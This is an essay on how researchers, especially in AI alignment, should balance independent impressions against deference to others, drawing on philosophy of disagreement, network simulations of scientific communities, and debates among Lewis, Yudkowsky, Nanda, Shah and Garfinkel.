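Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses a related argument to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. When a second discovery of the same thing adds little, society wants the effort divided so that somebody succeeds. According to Romero's (2017) account of the argument in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, scientists would spread out across research programmes to some extent even if each programme earned credit for its expected value, but rewarding only the winner draws more of them into the stronger programmes and brings the division of effort closer to optimal.

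Romero objects that the first discovery provides all of the benefit only if it is true. He cites an attempt to repeat published psychology experiments, in which about 39% of the findings held up, and a biotechnology company's attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, in which 11% held up. The cancer papers that failed this test had received about as many citations from other scientists as those that passed. The race to be first may be partly to blame for such failures. In ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), a researcher who helped simulate the priority rule says people who need to come first are tempted to cut corners.

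### When everybody sees the same results

In Kitcher's model, researchers choose an approach once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated what happens when they keep choosing and learn from each other's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his model with a group of doctors who have two drugs for the same disease. The doctors all know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new drug works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.

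Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives a thousand patients the drug they currently think is better, then updates by the rules of probability on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. In one version, every doctor sees everyone's results. In another, the doctors form a circle, and each sees only their own results and those of their two neighbours.

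The fully connected doctors agree sooner, but they are more likely to agree on the worse drug. Results from an unlucky run with the new drug reach all of them at once and may persuade them all to drop it. If they do, nobody produces more data about it, so they cannot discover the mistake. In the circle, the effect of an unlucky run spreads slowly, and a few doctors are likely to keep prescribing the new drug long enough for its advantage to show.

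Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined stomach samples from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then gave up the old idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which was a sensible response to what looked like a large and careful study. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, and three decades passed before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published the work that revived the idea and later won them a Nobel Prize.

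The simulated doctors exchange data but do not defer to anyone's opinion. By Aird's definition all their beliefs are independent impressions, so keeping impressions apart from adjusted beliefs would not have prevented their mistake. They go wrong because they all have the same evidence and act on it in the same way. Zollman found that either poor communication or very strong initial opinions could prevent this. When the doctors began with very strong opinions, the fully connected groups did best. But when such doctors were also poorly connected, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs *transient diversity*, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options properly and then ends.

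Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with different parameters and found that limiting communication helps only when learning is especially hard because there are few researchers, little data and two nearly equal options. In groups of six, raising the new drug's success rate to 51% cut the circle's advantage to about two percentage points, and raising it to 53% eliminated the advantage. With a hundred researchers and the original success rates, the circle always found the better drug and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

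Rosenstock and colleagues warn against using these models to argue that a real community should communicate less because its problem looks hard. Alignment research may look like such a case, since its researchers often struggle to tell which of two approaches is working better. But a community can't know in advance how far apart its options are, because that is what it is trying to find out, and other changes to the model reverse the effect. For example, well-connected groups do better if their members sometimes try the option they think is worse, or if some members are biased and want to sway the rest. They therefore call reducing communication a poor recommendation. Collecting more data, recruiting more researchers or having people deliberately test the less promising option all work better. Transient diversity was still beneficial across the models.

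Later work looks at other ways to keep a community diverse. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known aids to group problem solving, including errors in passing on information and people's reluctance to change their habits, work by keeping a group's solutions varied for longer. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. That result bears more directly on deference, because a field in which everybody copies the most successful researcher soon has only one solution to improve. However, Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, caution that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a theory that works.

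### Pursuing a view without believing it

If some researchers should work on the less likely approach, they need a way to do it wholeheartedly without deceiving themselves about its chances. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes an entomologist, Ellie, who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use them to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but she takes up the signalling theory because few people are working on it. She plans her research around it, defends it against objections and sometimes asserts it in print, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

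Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude *endorsement*. A person who endorses a theory treats it as a premise in her research, feels obliged to defend it and doesn't drop it at the first strong objection. She does so to help the field as a whole reach the truth. She may think the theory is improbable, but she must not know that it is false. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), Fleisher discusses features that can make a theory worth pursuing without being evidence for it, such as being easy to test or suggesting new experiments.

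Endorsement is neither an independent impression nor an all-things-considered credence. Ellie's own reasoning favours the warning theory, so her impression and her credence may well agree, but she endorses something else. Joan could likewise spend years on safety measures for AI systems that arrive by the end of 2032 while believing that they will probably arrive later. If asked how likely they were to arrive by then, she would still answer 35%.

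In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett starts from the fact that philosophers disagree about nearly everything. If they ought to lose confidence when equally able colleagues disagree, few can rationally believe the views they defend. Yet many would find it hollow to defend a position the way a debater defends one assigned at random. Barnett suggests that they instead hold whatever view seems right to them when they set aside evidence about who agrees or disagrees. His example is Pat, who finds the arguments for physicalism (roughly, the view that everything is physical) convincing. Most experts then turn against physicalism, but Pat finds their new arguments weak. Pat should probably become less confident that physicalism is true, but it would be odd to stop being a physicalist just because the view had become unpopular.

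Barnett's "inclination" is nearly the same as what Aird calls an independent impression. It can help a group for the same reason that the large committees choosing between two boxes did better without a shared expert. In Barnett's example, a team of five answers a yes-or-no logic problem by majority vote. Vi is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 75% of the time, independently of each other. The team is right slightly more often if all five vote for their own answers (93%) than if they all follow Vi (90%). So a member who has just heard Vi disagree should still vote for her own answer, even though she now thinks it is probably wrong. If Vi were right 97% of the time, the team would do better to follow her.

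Some philosophers worry that asserting what one doesn't believe is insincere. *A Defense of Endorsement* replies that endorsing a claim without believing it deceives nobody. That seems right when readers know the convention, but a newcomer who reads a confident paper about one approach to alignment may not. In *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, Buckwalter defends the opposite rule, that researchers should believe certain claims they publish, and argues that its benefits to research outweigh its drawbacks. A researcher could satisfy both sides by arguing for an approach as strongly as she likes and stating her credence in a footnote.

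### Why alignment researchers form inside views

When Neel Nanda was new to alignment, he kept hearing that he must form an "inside view". He took this to mean a clear argument in his own head that didn't rely on deferring to people, which is closer to an independent impression than to Kahneman's inside view. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, he recalls thinking that he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI was dangerous and which research would help. The task seemed impossible, and he almost gave up on the field.

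Nanda lists four reasons to form inside views in his 2022 post, though he is unsure about some of them. He doubts they would make his beliefs more accurate, since he can easily find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and average their opinions. He accepts that independent thinking helps the community notice mistakes, but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on that. Motivation matters a great deal to him because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, although he regards this as a fact about his own psychology. He also thinks research goes better when the researcher understands why it matters and what is really going on, since that understanding guides many small decisions every day.

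He illustrates the last reason with ten good researchers who all believe different things. Someone who trusts them equally should give each view a credence of 10%, but will get far more done by picking one researcher at random and fully adopting their view, even if only one of the ten is right. The argument holds only if a tenth of a person's time achieves much less than a tenth of what their full time would, which is plausible for research that takes years to learn. Picking at random is also a crude way to divide a community, because if ten newcomers did it independently, there would be about a 35% chance that none of them picked the correct view.

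In a later post of practical advice, Nanda called truer beliefs the obvious reason to form inside views. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He thinks the reason to form them is to do better research, and that arguments about whether deferring makes people more accurate are mostly irrelevant.

In Shah's example, a newcomer asks an expert what to work on, and the expert says "robustness", meaning roughly that AI systems should keep working well in unfamiliar conditions. That word summarises the expert's detailed picture of the problem, and a newcomer who starts a project without that picture will probably improve something other than what the expert had in mind. Suppose the newcomer has thought hard and favours a different topic. If they had to bet on which topic was more valuable, they should probably choose the expert's. But they might have a 1% chance of making valuable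 progress on the expert's topic and a 50% chance on their own, and the expert's topic is probably not fifty times as valuable.

Shah's point changes the ten-researcher example, which assumed that people are equally good at either approach. Suppose a researcher working on an approach that makes no sense to them has only a 0.1 chance of success if that approach is right. Seven people still favour A and three favour B. If they all defer and work on A, the group's chance of success falls from 0.68 to 0.66. If they all follow their impressions, it stays at 0.84. Moving one person who favours A over to B, which used to produce the ideal split, would now lower it to 0.83.

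Shah made an exception for a newcomer whom the expert is willing to mentor. The newcomer could carry out the expert's plans, and might achieve more that way than by working alone on either project. He could think of people without inside views who did good work under someone who had one, but of nobody who had done great independent safety research without one. Nanda agreed that anyone who wants to lead alignment research needs an inside view, and said he had undersold this. He had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, who often felt the same pressure. Shah set a lower standard for these people, which was to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions.

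Aird argued for specialisation by comparing people who choose careers by their own impressions to an economy in which everybody decides whether plumbing, politics or physics matters most and then does that, whatever their skills. He thought some people should specialise in working out what the community's all-things-considered beliefs ought to be, so that others could rely on them. Nanda tries hard to form his own views but defers a lot when he makes big decisions. Shah thought it reasonable to choose a research area by deferring and then to form an inside view within it. A person who does this may judge very well what to try next without having a reliable opinion about whether the area was the right choice.

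### What the models leave out

In Kitcher's model of research methods, a failed attempt only wastes effort, but in some decisions about AI, one group's mistake can harm everyone. Suppose a new AI system is unsafe to release, and each of ten groups that could release it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If the groups judge independently and each acts on its own impression, there is a 65% chance that at least one releases it. If more than half had to judge it safe before any group could release it, the chance of release would be about 1 in 7,000. The same variety of opinion that helps ten groups find a solution makes it likely that one of them will do something dangerous. Fleisher's account is consistent with this difference, since Fleisher confines endorsement to research and advises policy-makers to defer to experts.

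Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. This may not hold in alignment, where a method may pass every available test and still fail on a more capable system. Suppose each researcher on the wrong approach has a 5% chance of producing a convincing but false solution. If all ten researchers work on A, the chance of at least one such solution is 12%. With the 6 to 4 split it is 21%, because someone is always on the wrong approach. Dividing the work still makes a true solution more likely, but it also creates more work for the people who check solutions. Romero's evidence suggests that giving credit for coming first does little to reward them.

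The given list of approaches in Kitcher's and Strevens's models is also a simplification. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised these models, and Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an alternative in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches without knowing beforehand which parts are valuable. This is closer to alignment research, where much of the work consists of finding approaches to try. A community that divides its effort perfectly among the approaches it knows will still do badly if the one that works is not among them.

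Shared training makes it less likely that anyone will look for C. Nanda says one of his top priorities is to absorb as many of his mentor's ways of thinking as he can. This is probably the quickest way to become a good researcher, but if a mentor's students all come to favour A, acting on their impressions divides the work no better than deferring would. Their attempts may also fail for the same reason. In the extreme case where everyone on an approach succeeds or fails together, ten people on A have a 21% chance of success. Adding another hundred people to A would not raise that chance, but moving even one of the ten to B would raise it to 30%.

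How researchers divide their work also depends on who will pay them. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that institutions inside and outside science help to determine the division, as well as individual choices. The commenter who debated careers with Aird suggested deferring when there is an incentive to do so, such as a job offer, because the incentive is a sign that someone who can see the whole field thinks too few people are doing that work. This is sensible advice if the funders behind the jobs have reached their own conclusions. But if they all defer to the same few advisers, most jobs will be in the approaches those advisers favor, and people who follow the incentives will crowd into them, as the commenter feared.

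Like Kitcher's laboratory directors, a funder with an independent view can pay for a whole team to work on an approach that no single researcher would risk joining alone. How to divide money among conflicting views is a separate problem. Nanda thinks basically every alignment researcher with an idea for an agenda should get funding, including those whose agendas he considers worthless.

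## Arguments for and against adjusting to other people's beliefs

Joan's own reasoning led her to 50%, most of the colleagues she respects would say about 20%, and she settled on 35%. That midpoint gives her own judgement as much weight as all of theirs together. If there were nine such colleagues and she had weighted all ten views equally, she would have ended at 23%. If she had trusted only her own reasoning, she would have stayed at 50%. Philosophers disagree about which response is reasonable, and in 2017 Lewis and Yudkowsky defended nearly opposite answers.

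### Two people and one restaurant bill

A much-discussed example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007). You and four friends split a restaurant bill equally and add a 20% tip. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one of your friends gets $45. The two of you have been right equally often in past disagreements. Neither of you is more tired or has drunk more wine, and neither feels unusually sure of the answer. Christensen thinks you should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

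Your friend in this example is an *epistemic peer*, someone who has equally good evidence and is equally likely to judge it correctly. Christensen also describes two doctors who have examined the same patient and discussed the case. One is 65% confident in the simpler of two diagnoses, while the other is 65% confident in the one that fits the symptoms slightly better. The first doctor's diagnosis requires an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that it would be wrong to prescribe it while admitting that the other doctor's opinion has just as much support.

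In 2007 Christensen assumed that a given body of evidence has only one fully rational interpretation. He has since told 3:16, a philosophy magazine, that he no longer thinks the case for adjusting has much to do with it. The example of the doctors may show why, since the patient needs to know whose way of weighing symptoms is right more often, even if both ways are rational.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the *equal-weight view*, that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Elga imagines that you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right, then after ten such races you would credit yourself with about seven correct calls and your friend with about three. Elga considers it absurd that merely disagreeing, without seeing any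 official results, could give you evidence that you are the better judge.

He also describes two unwelcome consequences the view seems to have. You would apparently have to suspend judgement on nearly every disputed question in politics and philosophy, which is the worry Barnett started from. And if you had 99 peers, your own careful work would count for only a hundredth of your opinion, so you might as well take a poll.

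### Judging the other person fairly

A stubborn diner could reason that the share is $43, so the friend who said $45 must have made a mistake and can be ignored. The philosopher Richard Foley defended something close to this. As Christensen explains, he thought that when you know little about a person, their disagreeing with you can be enough to defeat their credibility. But a layperson could use the same reasoning to dismiss any number of experts.

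Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, defends the principle that you must assess someone who disagrees with you independently of your own initial reasoning on the disputed matter. Under this principle, Joan can trust her colleagues less if they have forecast badly before or haven't read the relevant research, but not just because they reject her argument about how AI research will speed up.

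Even people who defer a great deal to others need some limit. Elga would normally adopt his local forecaster's probability of snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. This exception is sensible for the weather, but in alignment it could apply so often that people would rarely defer, because some researchers react to a 99% chance of catastrophe as Elga would to the eggplants, while others react that way to a 1% chance.

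Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objected that the equal-weight view neglects the evidence the two people started with. In the 2005 version of his position, which Elga calls the "right-reasons view", at most one of them has judged the shared evidence correctly, and that person may reasonably keep their original belief. Kelly later defended a more moderate view, in which the original evidence and the disagreement both count. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they follow the equal-weight view and split the difference, they both end at 80%. It would be strange to call that reasonable when their evidence supports 30%.

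Kelly's point is sound but hard to use, because the person who misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as the person who read it correctly. In *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, Schoenfield (2023) similarly objects that accounts on which you may keep a belief if you got things right don't help someone who is wondering whether they did. Kelly's point does give people a reason to look at the evidence again before they average, for example by checking the restaurant bill with a calculator.

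Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of your own thinking *higher-order evidence*. Disagreement is one kind, and Schoenfield examines another, learning where a belief came from. In one of her examples, a coin flip decides whether a wall is red or blue, and a second decides which colour it appears to you. You would be right half the time if you trusted your eyes, so it isn't obvious why your credence in each colour should stay at 50%.

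The answer depends on how you measure accuracy. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between your credence in a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. If you stay at 0.5, you always score 0.25. If you move to 0.8 or 0.2 depending on how the wall looks, you score 0.04 half the time and 0.64 the other half, an average of 0.34. If the difference isn't squared, both policies average 0.5. Schoenfield prefers measures like the Brier score partly because people use their credences to make decisions they can't yet foresee.

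Joan could face a milder version of this problem. If she came to suspect that her forecast depends mostly on which research group happened to hire her first, she would have reason to be less sure of it, even if she had never met anyone who disagreed. She would not be deferring to anyone, because her reason would be doubt about her own thinking.

### Lewis's argument for strong modesty

Lewis applies the equal weight view to almost every question, and calls the result a strong form of *epistemic modesty*. He adds that you should give your own conviction less weight than that of someone better placed to judge.

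He starts with Adam and Beatrice from his double-counting example, who are equal in every respect that affects their accuracy. They argue at length about whether a tree is an oak and still end up with credences of 0.8 and 0.4. An outsider called Oliver knows nothing about the tree except these two numbers. His best guess is 0.6, and over ten thousand such arguments he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by favouring either person. Adam and Beatrice know that they are equals, so they have no better reason than Oliver to favour one of the numbers, and the correct credence shouldn't depend on which person you are.

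Adam might protest that he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already includes whatever he learned from the leaves. If Adam first averages and then moves back towards 0.8 because the leaves still look convincing, he counts his own evidence twice. (Lewis admits in a footnote that plain averaging fails in some cases, but expects a more precise rule to give much the same results.)

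He then extends the argument to larger groups, whose individual errors partly cancel out, and to people who know more than you do. If you can read an atomic clock, you learn nothing more about the time from your sundial. His rule of thumb is to find the people who could plausibly count as experts on a question and believe them if they agree. If they disagree, you should have little confidence in any answer.

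Lewis also tries to rebut the usual reasons for not adjusting to experts' beliefs. A poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly divided on whether the minimum wage puts low-skilled workers out of work. A beginner in economics may find an argument against the minimum wage that seems decisive, but the economists surely all know it already. Someone who thinks that economists are biased still has to explain why they themselves are less biased.

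Someone with new evidence should adopt the view they expect experts to hold after seeing it. They can test this expectation by showing experts the evidence. Lewis reports a suggestion that a contrarian and a sceptic could hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert's view shifts significantly towards the contrarian's, and otherwise the contrarian pays. Joan could make this bet with one of her colleagues, using an economist who studies automation.

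The example of Adam and Beatrice is hard to fault, but only because Lewis stipulates that they are equals. In real disagreements, people have to find out whether they are equals, and they often disagree about that too.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that how far to trust experts depends on their incentives. He compares the stock market with Japan's central bank. Thousands of well-paid people look for mispriced shares, and anyone who finds one can profit by trading, which also corrects the price. Yudkowsky would therefore never back his own opinion against the price of Microsoft shares. But only the Bank of Japan could change the country's money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. An outsider who spotted a mistake could neither fix it nor profit from it. So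 when economics bloggers he trusted wrote that the bank was creating too little money, he saw no reason to assume that the bank knew better. The bank soon reversed its policy, and he reports that real growth of 2.3% followed.

This example is weak evidence against modesty. Yudkowsky calls it cherry-picked. He later found that Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank, so he was siding with some experts against others. A commenter doubted that the bank had done so badly. Between 1992 and 2007, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and unemployment never rose above 5.6%. The argument about incentives could be right even if Yudkowsky was wrong about Japan.

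In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky concludes that he should check each case rather than trust himself in general. He once feared that his girlfriend had suffered brain damage when she was having her first migraine, and the emergency staff were right to be calm. But he also got rid of his dandruff with a shampoo he found online, years after a dermatologist's treatment had failed. He warns that people who look for broken institutions will find them whether or not they are there. He also argues that picking the right side in a dispute among experts takes far less work than becoming an expert, just as it is easier to guess which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race than to win it yourself.

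Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky argues against judging your own reliability only by a broad class to which you belong. Dreamers often believe they are awake. If a third of the people who believe this at any moment are dreaming, someone who considered nothing else would put their chance of being awake at 67%. But a person who is awake has much better evidence. He argues that someone who has practised forecasting and kept score may likewise take this into account, even though a crank might also claim to be good at forecasting.

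Lewis could accept all of this because Adam and Beatrice, unlike a sleeper and a waking person, are equals in everything that affects their accuracy. The argument does defeat a lazier kind of modesty, the view that people should assume they are average because anyone might be deluded.

### Modesty about modesty, and who counts as a peer

The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject, so its supporters should apparently lose confidence in it. Lewis accepts that only a minority of epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, hold views like his. He replies that his opponents may be claiming that people have a right to stand firm, not that those who do are more accurate. He adds that milder views face the same problem, and proposes being modest about everything except modesty itself.

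That exception is awkward for someone who warns others against making exceptions for their favourite arguments. But the objection doesn't justify full confidence in one's own impressions. If Joan cannot decide between keeping her 50% and giving everyone's view equal weight, which yields 23%, she might reasonably choose the midpoint of 36.5%, which is close to the 35% she settled on.

Deciding who counts as a peer is a more serious difficulty. Elga sets aside how to judge an adviser's ability, which he considers as large a question as when evidence supports a hypothesis. But he argues that in tangled disputes, people disagree about so many connected matters that they seldom have an independent basis for rating each other as peers. His view therefore doesn't require them to suspend judgement about nearly everything.

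The philosophy paper *Disagreement* (2012) applies the sceptical argument to disagreement with an *acknowledged* peer, so people who acknowledge no peers can escape it. The opposite extreme is no better. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* warns that if you treated everyone you talked to as an equal and gave up whatever you couldn't prove to their satisfaction, you would have almost no beliefs left.

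Lewis himself raises some of the hardest cases. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that vastly more powerful explosives were coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have predicted them. In another case, most people believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. Lewis arrives at a credence of 0.1 that God exists. He mostly discounts popular belief because people pick it up from each other, and the views of philosophers of religion because believers are probably more likely to enter the field.

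These corrections are sensible, but Lewis had to make them himself, and he admits that making them starts to resemble reasoning about the question directly. He suggests two shortcuts. One is to check whether the rival groups have talked and, if so, which changed its mind. The other is to look for a third party that heard both sides and had to decide, as the American government did when it paid for the bomb.

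Lewis also doubts that bad incentives help outsiders as much as Yudkowsky thinks. A drug company wants favourable results, but they are easier to get if the drug works. The contrarians he has watched are right more often than chance, but wrong more often than right. Learning that experts have bad incentives is a reason to trust them less, but by itself it should only make you less certain. To prefer your own view, you also need a reason to think you have avoided their mistake.

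Yudkowsky argued in *Living in an Inadequate World* that MIRI's researchers could spend years on a problem without having to publish constantly, as academics must, because individual donors paid for their work. This is a good reason to expect MIRI to make different mistakes from academics, but whether it makes fewer depends partly on what the donors reward.

### Whom to trust about AI risk

Someone who wants to defer to others about AI risk could choose from several groups. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have spent little time on the arguments about catastrophe. Alignment researchers know the arguments, but people who found them unconvincing mostly went to work on something else. Professional forecasters have good records, mainly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Employees of AI companies may see new systems first, but they have money and careers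 at stake. Two friends who disagree about a restaurant bill can compare their records on past bills and check the answer with a calculator, but nobody has a record of predicting what happens when AI systems become far more capable than people.

Lewis has a similar problem in his work on biological catastrophes, where there are few established experts. He tries to imagine a crowd of people at least as reasonable as himself studying the question, and asks whether they would agree with him. This can curb enthusiasm for a pet theory, but it doesn't give him any information he didn't already have.

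In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) tried to use Yudkowsky's past predictions to decide how much to defer to him. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view on Yudkowsky's authority. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

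In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky predicted transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute, including Yudkowsky's confidence in early arguments for AI risk that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps. Garfinkel put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent. He called his examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky.

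A list of someone's worst predictions can suggest which way they tend to err, but judging how much weight they deserve compared with other people also requires counting their successes and searching everyone else's old writing just as hard. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support his overall claim, but he still held that the first person to recognise a problem isn't necessarily the best at predicting how it will turn out.

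Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, called a mixed record "the price of entry" for people who break new ground. He thought other researchers had cleaner-looking records mostly because they had made few big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to correct for this and then give Yudkowsky's view substantial weight.

Ngo also noticed that judging people by their records in this way favours those who publish their all-things-considered credences over those who publish their impressions. Readers who trust the people with better records may then be following people who are themselves deferring to others, while those who came up with the ideas lose influence. Grace's proposal to score impressions and beliefs separately would make that mistake easier to avoid.

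Ngo thought that deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that exact credences mattered much less. Shah replied that credences matter a great deal to anyone who has to act now. Preventing a future pandemic from wiping out humanity is worth little if AI will do so anyway. A 50% chance of extinction from AI halves the value of that work. At 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the value falls by a factor of 10,000. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, which would still reduce the value by a factor of 20.

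Ngo objected to adopting one of someone's estimates without their related beliefs. He inferred that Yudkowsky thought extra money would do little to reduce AI risk. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger but not his pessimism about the remedies might follow a plan that nobody they trusted would endorse.

Garfinkel distinguished between being an innovative thinker and having credences that deserve unusual weight, and much of the disagreement depends on that distinction. A newcomer could reasonably read Yudkowsky's arguments before anyone else's and still give his probability no more weight than another researcher's. But the newcomer has to form their own impression to decide how convincing the arguments are.

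### Why modest people still need impressions

Lewis agrees that a community in which everyone only deferred would stop learning. With his two kinds of credence, people can argue for their own models while accepting that they are probably wrong where experts disagree. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who promotes his own theories of the economy but says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy. Lewis concedes that some people may find it hard to spend their lives on a theory they expect to fail. He also complains that effective altruists defer too much to a few of their own leaders and give too little attention to outside experts.

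Suppose Joan and her nine colleagues all took modesty so far that they stopped forming their own impressions, and each reported the average of the other nine answers. They could all say 23% for years, or just as easily 5% or 90%, because any number would satisfy the rule if everyone gave it. If a new factory then ended the chip shortage, none of them would change their answer until somebody worked out what it meant for AI.

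## Can a researcher tell which beliefs are their own?

Joan can report an independent impression only if she can work out what she would think without her colleagues' opinions. Two readers of *Independent impressions* doubted that people can do this for long. Emrik thought that independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs would keep influencing each other. Abhinand Shibu wondered whether the two would "bleed into each other", with people accepting a belief on trust and later mistaking it for their own conclusion. Neither offered evidence, but Joan has spent years listening to people she respects and has no record of what she thought before she met them.

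### What Joan would have to remove

Joan's forecast depends on how many advanced chips the world produces, what it costs to train a large AI system and how researchers at the leading laboratories spend their time. She has verified none of this herself. Under Salamon and Rayhawk's rule, which counts only evidence a person has checked, she would have almost no impression to report.

In a comment on *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, Hanson (2009) liked the idea of separate words for direct and indirect evidence but asked where to draw the line. Suppose he has just looked something up in an encyclopedia, while someone else vaguely remembers looking it up long ago. Does he have an impression or a belief? Another reader pointed out that some languages mark such differences in their grammar. In Eastern Pomo, a Native American language, the verb ending shows whether the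 speaker knows something directly, sensed it without seeing it, inferred it or heard it from others. That wouldn't settle Hanson's question, since both encyclopedia readers would presumably have to use the hearsay ending, as would someone passing on a rumour.

Aird's rule leaves Joan with much more, because it allows facts and reasons she got from others. But a forecast depends on the answers to many smaller questions, and people defer on some of those too. Rohin Shah, for example, said he had an inside view on "biological anchors", a method that forecasts AI timelines by comparing the computing power needed to train an AI system with estimates from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. But he had not looked into the data behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and he deferred to others on that. Any date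 he got from the method would therefore depend partly on other people's judgement, even though his opinion of the method was his own.

Neel Nanda thinks it is wildly impractical to form a view without any deference. AI timelines, for example, involve economics, computer hardware, finance, politics and more, and he guesses that nobody is close to being an expert in all of them. He advises people to break a large claim into smaller claims, then break those down in turn. Shah thinks that how far someone can continue this before having to defer is a good measure of how detailed their inside view is.

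If we follow Shah, independence is a matter of degree, and it makes more sense to ask about it one claim at a time. Joan might say that she worked out for herself how much AI could speed up research but took her forecast of chip production from an industry analyst. Her listeners learn more from this than from hearing that she is 50% independent, since they couldn't otherwise know that her number depends partly on the analyst's opinion.

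### Arguments that nobody passed on

A community can also shape its members' beliefs without anyone deferring, because it affects which arguments they hear. Suppose there are twelve independent arguments about whether AI will reach Joan's level by the end of 2032, six on each side, and each should multiply the odds by 1.5 in the direction it favours. Joan starts at 50%, and if she heard all twelve she would end at 50%. But her colleagues find the arguments for early arrival more interesting, so they repeat all six of those and only two of the others. Joan judges all eight correctly and ends with odds of 1.5⁴ to 1, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%.

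By Aird's definition, the 84% is entirely her own. Rechecking the eight arguments would not help, because she made no mistake about any of them. She would need to find the other four, and the people most likely to know them are those who lost interest in the subject or never took it up.

A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* had a similar worry about effective altruists. They may have thought more than others about whether AI could cause human extinction, but the commenter believed their motives made them a biased sample. *Ingroup deference* suggests a partial correction. If a community's beliefs were unusual from the start, its members have a reason to move towards outsiders' views. One reply was that effective altruists have always been more open than most people to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and that more and more of these have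 since come about. If so, their unusual starting point looks like an advantage. Joan could reasonably give both points some weight, but she couldn't learn from either what the missing arguments are.

### Trying to ignore what one knows

Even if Joan decided exactly what to remove, she might not be able to remove it. Psychologists have studied a similar task for about fifty years. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. Fischhoff also told the others which outcome had happened, but he gave each of four groups a different outcome, so most of what he told them was false.

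In one version, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised its judged probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

That might be reasonable, since people can learn from how things turned out. Fischhoff's second experiment comes closer to what Joan is trying to do. He gave 80 students the passages with their outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the outcomes. In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcomes.

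| What students who knew an outcome had to do | Average increase in that outcome's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Estimate the probabilities | 10.8 |
| Answer as if they didn't know the outcome | 9.2 |
| Guess how students who didn't know it had answered | 8.7 |

The instruction to ignore the outcome therefore made little difference, and the small reductions may have been due to chance. But the results varied between events. Students who tried to ignore a British victory over the Gurkhas gave it an average probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from students who had never read about one. Fischhoff attributed the weaker results for that event to chance as well.

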